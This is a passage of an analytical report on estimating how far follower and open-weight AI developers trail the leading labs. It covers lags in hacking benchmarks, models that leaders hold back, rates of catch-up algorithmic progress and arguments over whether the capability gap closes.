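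Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months that the institute had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. So the lag in hacking narrowed, while the broader lag measured by the WeirdML team grew. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether followers will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made an unusually large jump in April 2026. CAISI's scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, suggest the size of that jump. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

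The next test came a month later with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which went on sale on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. One week after the release, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

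K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark that was 2.6 points lower, so small differences between such scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability. The institutes did not give a lag in months for K3. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed them to run only some of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

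A score for K3.1 Pro would be even harder to interpret. Constantin reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training, so a low score could reflect the developer's choice rather than a limit on what it can build. Using such a score to estimate when followers gained a capability would overstate the lag.

In the autumn, the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it used the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further post-training. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026).

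That lag may be longer than the British institute's four months on narrow tasks only because the two are counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. If the study counts in the same way, the lag was four to five months on the day Z.ai announced the model.

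### Models that leaders hold back

All these lags are measured from when a leader announces or releases a model, but the leader may already have been using it for some time. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Because of the model's hacking skills, Anthropic didn't offer it to the public even then, and let only selected partners that maintain important software use it, solely for cybersecurity.

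Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic and found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. How long the follower took depends on which event starts the clock:

- If the clock starts when Anthropic's staff began using the model, on 24 February, GLM-5.3 was 171 days behind at its announcement, or 5.6 months.
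- If it starts with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, the lag was 129 days, or 4.2 months.
- If it starts when Anthropic first sold a model of this class to the general public, Claude Fable 5 in June, the lag was only about two months.

The longest of these lags is almost three times the shortest, though the two developers and the skill are the same. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before, but they count to the date of their article, six weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. They also compare what the two models can do without establishing that they do it equally well, so the lag until a model fully matches Mythos Preview could be longer.

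Followers hold models back too, for testing or while they prepare a launch. What matters for the question of who can build a capability is the time between the two developers' first having it:

lag in building = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

For GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, the lag in building was 129 + 42 days, minus the time Z.ai held its own model before releasing it. If that was two weeks, the lag was 157 days. Anthropic's 42 days are approximate because the early version may have been weaker than the final one, and Anthropic's researchers may have known what it could do before the rest of the staff had access.

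The error also affects the scores. From June 2026, Anthropic sold the same model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without those safeguards (Anthropic 2026). With version 5.2, Anthropic again offers the Mythos form only to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic lists results only for Mythos 5.2. An analyst who tested only the public form would get almost the right score for the leader in most fields, but one that is far too low in cybersecurity.

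Some models never receive an index score. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a system Google DeepMind announced on 8 May, as unreleased and without an ECI score.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long they typically hold a model before releasing it, and one case of 42 days isn't enough to tell. The delay could become much longer for AGI, as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for being so capable. If a leader kept an AGI to itself for a year, public benchmarks would understate its lead by up to a year. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against such delays, partly because a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power in the leading company and leaves society less able to understand and react to what AI can do.

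### Choosing a test and reporting a range

The right test depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know when cheap open-weight models will be good enough for ordinary work can use a public index and release dates, with the closed models' safeguards left on. To estimate when a dangerous skill will be out of its developer's control, it is better to test that skill with private questions and measure the lag from the date the leader announced the model, even if few people could use it. Estimating who could build AGI requires private tests that include long tasks, with the lag measured from when the leader first had the model.

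The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Find results for the same follower on at least one public index, one private test and one long task.
2. Check who ran the follower's model. Prefer testers who ran the weights themselves and reproduced one of the developer's published scores.
3. For each result, work out the lag between releases.
4. Add the leader's holding time if anyone knows it, and subtract the follower's. If nobody does, add a month or two to the upper end of the range only.
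5. Report the shortest and longest lags, with the one from the most relevant test as the central estimate.

For GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, the third step gives these figures:

| Test | First closed model at that level | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | – | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
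| CAISI, hacking overall | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

The British and American institutes found the same match using different hacking tests, so 4.3 months is a fairly solid figure for the lag on short hacking tasks. Six months is a better central estimate of the lag in building a model of the same general quality. The matched models' holding times are unknown, but using Mythos Preview's 42 days as a stand-in would raise the upper end from 6.7 to about eight months. The range to report is therefore three to eight months. A range whose longest lag is less than twice its shortest is probably based on only one kind of test.

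## Estimating how fast the compute cost of a fixed capability falls

Lags of three to eight months describe companies like Z.ai, which can pay for large training runs. How soon a poorer group could build the same model depends on how fast the cost of training it falls. That cost is the product of two things:

cost of a training run = training compute × price per FLOP

The price per FLOP falls slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes about 1.3× a year of the fall in the price of running open-weight models to cheaper hardware. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, implies 1.4× a year. At 1.3×, someone who can afford a thousandth of a training run would have to wait 26 years to afford the whole run if only chip prices changed. Rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce, even if the chips get faster.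 For many groups to be able to build AGI within a few years, the compute needed to train it has to fall much faster than the price of chips.

### Why followers need less compute than leaders did

Better methods have two effects that need separate measures. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁴ today, catch-up progress is 10× per year. *Frontier algorithmic progress* is the yearly gain in capability that better methods give a leader whose compute stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates this gain at about seven ECI points a year, with a range from two to twelve.

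Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier algorithmic progress, because the first model to reach a capability and the later models that match it with less compute both exist. Measuring frontier progress directly would require a leader to train a model with new methods on an older model's compute budget, which it has little reason to do.

Catch-up progress can be much faster because a follower can train on the answers of the leader's model, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into that model. The follower also knows that the capability is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since other companies put effort into repeating a breakthrough once one company has made it.

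Leaders also sometimes use more compute than they need, which makes it easy for followers to use less. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, scored higher on the ECI after a final run of 2.8 million chip-hours on slower chips.

One pair of models isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days, and a tenfold fall over that time would be 640× if it continued at the same pace for a year. Nobody in the debate defends a yearly factor that high. The first follower makes savings that the next one can't repeat, so a rate calculated from a few months is a poor guide to a whole year.

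### How researchers estimate the yearly factor

For years the standard answer was that the training compute for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They scored each model on how well it predicted the next token in standard collections of text. Prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more weights (N) and more training tokens (D). Ho and colleagues added a term for the date, so that each year's better methods act like a larger model and more data:

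error = A ÷ (effective N)^α + B ÷ (effective D)^β

effective N = N × e^(p × years), effective D = D × e^(q × years)

They estimated the constants from the 231 models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates, p and q, add up to the growth rate of effective compute. On their estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. To turn a halving time into a yearly factor:

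yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

Eight months gives 2.8×, and the interval runs from 1.8× to 5.3×.

This figure is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so it leaves out later gains from training models to reason. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower if this assumption is wrong.

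In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other colleagues replaced text prediction with a general capability score, the forerunner of the ECI, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about nine ECI points. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

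This method is sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20×. The formula also derives both catch-up progress and frontier algorithmic progress from the same change in b. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled from others, so the main estimate leaves out part of a follower's advantage.

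Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They sorted models into bands of similar capability, each about seven ECI points wide, and started each band with the first model whose training compute they knew. They then kept every later model that had used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through the results. Across the ten bands with enough models, the median fall in compute was about 10× a year, but two bands gave 2× and one gave 400×. Because each band had so few models, they treated the result as a rough check.

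Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) relies mainly on this direct method. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he measured how quickly the least compute used to reach that score fell. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. He argues that there is no reason to exclude distilled models when measuring catch-up progress, because followers will use leaders' models whenever they can.

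Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to 40× a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looked only at open models, which many hosts compete to serve, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, leaving a decline of about 3× a year. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose 3× to 18× a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer.

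Prices per token fall much faster, by about 82× a year on Scher's weighting. They overstate the saving because newer models write far more tokens to answer the same question, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted the total cost of answering. Falling prices are evidence about who can use a capability. They are also indirect evidence about who can build one, because a smaller model is usually cheaper both to train and to run.

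| Source | What falls | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given text-prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8×–5.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, formula | Training compute for a given capability score | 6× | 1×–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | The same | 10× | 2×–400× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Training compute for a given Artificial Analysis score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2×–200× around a personal estimate of 20× |
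| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of reaching a given benchmark score | 5×–10× | about 3× from better methods alone |
| Tadepalli | Four published estimates combined, one of them for running costs | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |

Tadepalli's low October 2026 estimate gives most weight to the compute needed to run models, because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a company could run on fixed hardware. It therefore doesn't overturn the higher estimates. Who could train a model depends on training compute, which is covered in separate rows.

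### The argument over 60× a year

A critic commenting on Scher's post said his result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The next efficient model to match such a leader looks like a sudden advance. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute, so the trend line at that score falls by 30,000× a year. In a similar case in the *Rosetta Stone*, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, over a year.

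Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted average dropped from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the change was large for removing only two models. Scher had to leave out many closed models because their developers don't publish training compute. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first, and with less compute, leaving it out makes the compute needed appear to fall faster than it did.

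The critic also pointed out that later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and Scher accepted this as a limitation. This probably matters a good deal, because a public benchmark seems to have overstated GLM-5.2's ability, judging by CAISI's private test.

Scher and his critic disagreed most about reasoning models, whose long answers move part of the cost from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B was ten times cheaper to train than Qwen2.5-72B, but it costs more to run because its answers are much longer. Scher replied that algorithmic progress means finding new techniques that get more out of the same training compute. He added that running costs are small next to the budgets of people who might do harm, citing a study in which working software attacks cost about $24 each. The critic answered that running costs matter for the hardest tasks that today's models can do.

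Scher's measure is the right one for judging who could build AGI, because a group that can't pay for the training run will never have a model to use. But AGI would be useful mainly for long and difficult work, and running it could be expensive. An analyst should therefore treat running costs as a separate expense the follower must cover, and leave them out of the yearly factor.

The critic thought the wild results at some levels discredited the method, while Scher took them as a reason for wide intervals. But the critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

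### What the older figures measure

Three well-known figures seem to support a slower rate: the halving every eight months, a guess of about 4× a year (a halving every 6 months) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the 3× a year (every 7.5 months) that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence because the figures measure three different things.

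Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure largely reflects growing compute. Around 2018, developers of language models switched from a kind of neural network called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. If developers had then changed only the size of their runs until 2025, and the advantage had grown tenfold, Ho and colleagues' approach would record a tenfold improvement in methods even though the methods had stayed the same since the switch.

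Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice in his estimate of 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable, though several readers thought Amodei meant only the current rate. Byrnes accepts the third figure and attributes it mainly to distillation, since each new generation of large models helps developers train better small ones.

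Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations of that period from a small model, one at a time, and measured the effect. These innovations explained less than 10× of the gain, and others that they assessed only from the literature explained less than another 10×. They then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the rest came from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such methods account for most of the decade's gains in pretraining.

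Josephson reached a similar conclusion with a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Together, three methods that work at any size cut compute by a factor of 3.5, while the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs.

In his reply, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepted much of the criticism. In the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. But the experiments covered only 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure depends on the trend holding over another factor of 100,000 in compute. The experiments also left out post-training. Ho also notes that methods that need larger runs can't explain why models have recently improved without much growth in compute.

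Better data can help explain why the compute cost of a fixed capability falls. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) supports this by noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labeling companies, each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from big AI developers. Ho finds the argument strongest for data written by other models. After weighing both explanations, Ho estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

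For followers, these explanations matter more than the exact rate. A method that works only in very large runs will help a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars but do little for a group whose run is a thousand times smaller. Small groups can benefit more easily from gains in data, provided they can buy the data or generate it with somebody else's model. If leaders closed off both options, catch-up progress could drop well below the rates of 2023 to 2025.

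### A forecast that has come due

Scher attached a forecast to his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

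The forecast can't be checked cleanly because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in the meantime. In version 4.0, harder tests replaced three that the best models had mastered, and the top score became 51, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported. No score on the new scale corresponds directly to the old 65. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped another mastered test and gave more weight to private questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It replaced more tests in version 4.3, and version 5.0 was in use by 1 November, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

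Other evidence shows that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level had become ordinary. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives it an ECI of 144, which ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and later 100th of 242. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with only 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, as Willison reported. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can't have scored above 42 on version 4.0 of that index, since that was the best result of any open-weight model at the time. Even allowing for changes between versions, the smaller model exceeded DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level by a wide margin.

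Whether it did so with as little compute as the forecasts required is harder to tell. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active at a time and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's models of that generation activate about 37 billion weights at a time, so 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba used as many tokens and Qwen 3.8 27B activates all its weights, the run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 15 times Scher's forecast and above the top of both intervals.

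But Qwen 3.8 27B is much better than the forecast required, and a weaker model trained with the same recipe would have needed less compute. If ten times the compute adds nine ECI points, a model with a fifteenth of the compute would score about 11 points lower. Scher's forecast would then hold if Qwen 3.8 27B has an ECI of about 155 or more, the level of Muse Spark. That is plausible for a model one point behind GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The forecast therefore looks possible but unproven, and the fall could also have been only 2× or 3×.

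Anyone making such a forecast should name a fixed set of tests they can run themselves and keep a copy of the questions. An index that its makers keep updating is useful for comparing current models but poorly suited to checking a forecast a year later.

### From a yearly factor to a date

Once an analyst has chosen a yearly factor, a short formula turns it into a waiting time:

years until a budget B suffices = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(g)

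C is the training compute of the first model with the capability, B is the compute the follower has available for its own run, and g is the yearly factor. The logarithms can use any base, as long as both use the same one.

Take Grok 4, whose training compute of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost some $800 million at the prices assumed earlier. A group with $800,000 can afford a thousandth of that, so C ÷ B is 1,000. At 10× a year, the wait is log(1,000) ÷ log(10) = 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years. Other yearly factors give these results:

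| Yearly factor g | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Thousandfold gap if chips also get 1.3× cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

For a thousandfold gap, assuming that the compute needed falls 10× a year rather than 3× shortens the estimated time to close the gap by more than three years, while assuming 60× rather than 20× shortens it by about seven months. Whether the low, older estimates apply therefore matters more than whether Scher's highest figure is right. To close a thousandfold gap in two years, the compute needed would have to fall by √1,000, or about 32×, each year.

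The gap for the next few large companies is closer to tenfold, which closes in about one or two years if the compute cost falls by 3× to 10× a year. These estimates leave out the time a follower needs to prepare and complete a training run, which can take several months.

B should exclude the part of the follower's budget that goes on experiments. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If a follower spends three-quarters of its budget on experiments, B is only a quarter of the total, which adds 0.6 years to the wait if g is 10× a year and 1.3 years if g is 3×. If B is in dollars, g should include the fall in hardware prices. If B is in FLOP and the follower's supply grows each year, the analyst should multiply g by that growth. Doing both counts the cheaper chips twice.

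The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which the history of GPT-2 gives reason to doubt. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model called nanochat. That training run took three hours on one eight-chip machine and cost $73, as Byrnes recounts, though nanochat had the benefit of carefully selected educational text.

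The cost fell about 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. If hardware accounted for 1.3× a year, better methods and data accounted for the remaining 1.9×. If methods and data had instead improved 10× a year, the $43,000 run would have cost less than half a cent by 2026, even without savings on chips. Karpathy may not have reached the lowest possible cost, but he is very unlikely to have missed it by a factor of more than 10,000.

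Another comparison over a long period gives a similar result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2× to 5× a year. The high estimates come from periods of two years or less.

There are two possible explanations. Progress may have become faster since 2023, when developers began to train on the outputs of strong models and to teach models to reason. In that case the recent rates are the right guide. Or the savings may come mostly in the first year or so, when the first model still uses more compute than it needs and many companies are trying to match it. If the compute needed for a capability fell 20× in the first year and 3× a year after that, a thousandfold gap would take 4.6 years to close, twice as long as at a steady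 20× a year.

The evidence can't yet separate the two, so an analyst should use different rates for different gaps. For a gap of tenfold or less, which closes within a year or two, 10× a year is a reasonable central figure. For a thousandfold gap, a range is better, from about two years at a steady 20× a year to more than six years at 3×.

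## Judging whether cheaper training closes the gap with the leaders

If a group needs two to six years before it can afford to train a model as good as today's best, the leaders will have better models by then. The leaders also benefit from the better methods and cheaper chips that make this possible, and can train a stronger model for the same money. Researchers disagree about whether followers can ever close the gap under these conditions, partly because they define closing it differently.

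### How one improvement helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the problem with a single function:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f converts dollars into FLOP, then FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve the first conversion and better methods improve the second, so f rises over time.

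As training becomes more efficient, it takes less investment to reach a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. This is the *access effect*. Every actor, including the leaders, can also get a better model for the same money, which is the *performance effect*.

To see both effects with numbers, suppose that money goes ten times as far each year and that, as before, ten times the compute adds about nine ECI points. If a leader investing $800 million reaches a score of 150 in year 0, then after t years an actor investing i dollars reaches:

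score = 150 + 9 × log₁₀(i × 10ᵗ ÷ $800 million)

| Year | Leader ($800 million) | Large follower ($80 million) | Small group ($800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 141 | 123 |
| 1 | 159 | 150 | 132 |
| 2 | 168 | 159 | 141 |
| 3 | 177 | 168 | 150 |

The access effect comes from setting the score to 150 and solving for i. The capability costs $80 million after one year and $800,000 after three. The performance effect raises every actor's score by nine points a year. By year 3 all three actors have the capability, but the leader is still 27 points ahead of the small group, as it was at the start.

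Pilz and colleagues first assume that investment stays constant, then relax that assumption because leaders have raised theirs quickly. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's total compute bill is now growing fourfold a year. If the leader in the example quadrupled its investment every year, it would score 193 in year 3, and its lead over the large follower would grow from nine points to 25. The followers would still reach 150 in years 1 and 3, because what they can afford doesn't depend on the leader's spending.

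The leader's spending matters for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. By year 3, a leader that quadruples its spending every year would be investing 640 times as much as the large follower and 64,000 times as much as the small group. If it reached a new capability that year, the large follower would need 2.8 years instead of one to match it on an unchanged budget, and the small group would need 4.8 years instead of three. An estimate of how long followers would wait for AGI should therefore use the compute gap expected when the leader builds it.

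Leaders can also keep improvements to themselves, which raises f for them alone. A performance ceiling, however, helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved their accuracy since.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are approaching a ceiling of their own. They measure performance by *loss*, the error a model makes in predicting the next token, and relate it to training compute C with a formula from earlier research:

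loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the error below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above 1.7 by 30%, so each increase removes less error than the one before.

They compare a leader with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with that budget, at a time when it bought one of the best models in the world. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, for both developers equally. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss then has the form:

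gap = A × [(1.4 × 2.8)ᵗ × C₀]^(−0.155) − A × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6)ᵗ × C₀]^(−0.155)

A is the 1,070 from the first formula, and C₀ is the compute both developers start with, 10²⁰ FLOP. Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster. The gap starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, and falls to 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. After ten years the leader would be paying about $340 million for a training run, and its loss would be only slightly lower than the follower's.

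The twenty-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the leader would by then be spending more than $100 trillion on one training run, and its spending would have to stop growing long before that. This doesn't weaken the argument, because the gap changed little when Gundlach and colleagues tried slower and halted growth in spending.

The assumption that loss captures what matters is more fragile. At the ten-year mark, the leader has used 336,000 times as much compute as the follower. At nine ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that puts the leader 50 points ahead, even though the two are almost level on loss. For comparison, 29 points separate the first GPT-4 from Muse Spark.

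Gundlach and colleagues also note that their formula describes learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data written by other models, and much recent progress has come from those methods. A leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks with several steps that must all succeed. Their data on open models, which used the number of weights as a proxy for training compute, were inconclusive, though if anything the gap in benchmark scores looked constant or growing.

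A comparison of the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price showed clearer convergence, but that is evidence about the ability to use a model rather than to build one.

### How the choice of measure decides the result

A year later, three of the same researchers returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the measures of performance on which the gap closes. A software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours might want fewer mistakes in each batch. Since success rates can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually notice little difference between cheap and expensive models. Another engineer might want to hand over the longest possible task. Task length has no upper limit, so a more expensive model will always be worth having.

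In mathematical terms, let P(C) be performance on some measure for a given amount of compute. The follower's compute, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor a each year, and the leader's by a larger factor b. The gap closes if

P(C₀ × bᵗ) − P(C₀ × aᵗ) → 0 as t grows

This gives two conditions:

- If P has an upper limit, the gap always closes. Both developers approach the limit, and the leader runs out of room.
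- If P has no limit and grows smoothly, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log(log C).

The double logarithm is the border between a gap that widens and one that closes. If P is log C, the gap is t × log(b ÷ a), which grows every year. If P is log(log C), the gap settles at a constant, log(log b ÷ log a). If P grows more slowly with C than log(log C), the gap shrinks to zero.

The ECI rises roughly in line with log C, so it belongs to the measures on which a leader that keeps raising its spending faster pulls away for ever. Yet most of the benchmarks that make up the index are scored from 0 to 100%, and on each of these the gap must eventually close. Fogelson and colleagues give several such pairs:

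| Skill | Measure on which the gap closes | Measure on which it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Share of games won against people | Strength against other programs, if draws don't cap it |
| Long tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task that succeeds half the time |
| Answering questions | Share answered correctly | Number of nines in the success rate (99%, 99.9% and so on) |

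A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so it is enough for anyone who only needs to beat people, even though bigger computers play far better.

These results hold in the long run, which may be far off. On a measure with an upper limit, the gap first widens and then narrows, so a rich developer can keep its advantage for many years before it fades. The result also requires some progress in chips and methods to keep reaching the follower. Fogelson and colleagues note that private methods would slow convergence, though any steady yearly improvement, however small, would eventually bring it about. The results are therefore not enough to support a claim that the gap will close within two years.

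### The argument from a tenfold compute gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* that companies spending so much less probably can't make up the difference in the near term by using their compute better.

His reason is that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and he looks for gains that do:

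- **Inventing better methods.** Scarcity pushes followers such as DeepSeek towards efficient designs. But trying out ideas also takes compute, and the transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** Leaders can copy too, especially from followers who publish their work. A follower who learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders carry on.
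- **Training on the leaders' models.** This helps followers most. Ho guesses that it saves them several times the compute, though less than tenfold.

Ho calls the evidence "patchy" and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let followers catch up completely. Several parts of the argument can be tested.

The tenfold gap is in total spending, which includes serving customers and running experiments, so a follower with few customers can put a larger share of its spending into building its next model. The gap between individual training runs may also be a poor measure of the gap between the models, because developers use compute with very different efficiency, as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B showed.

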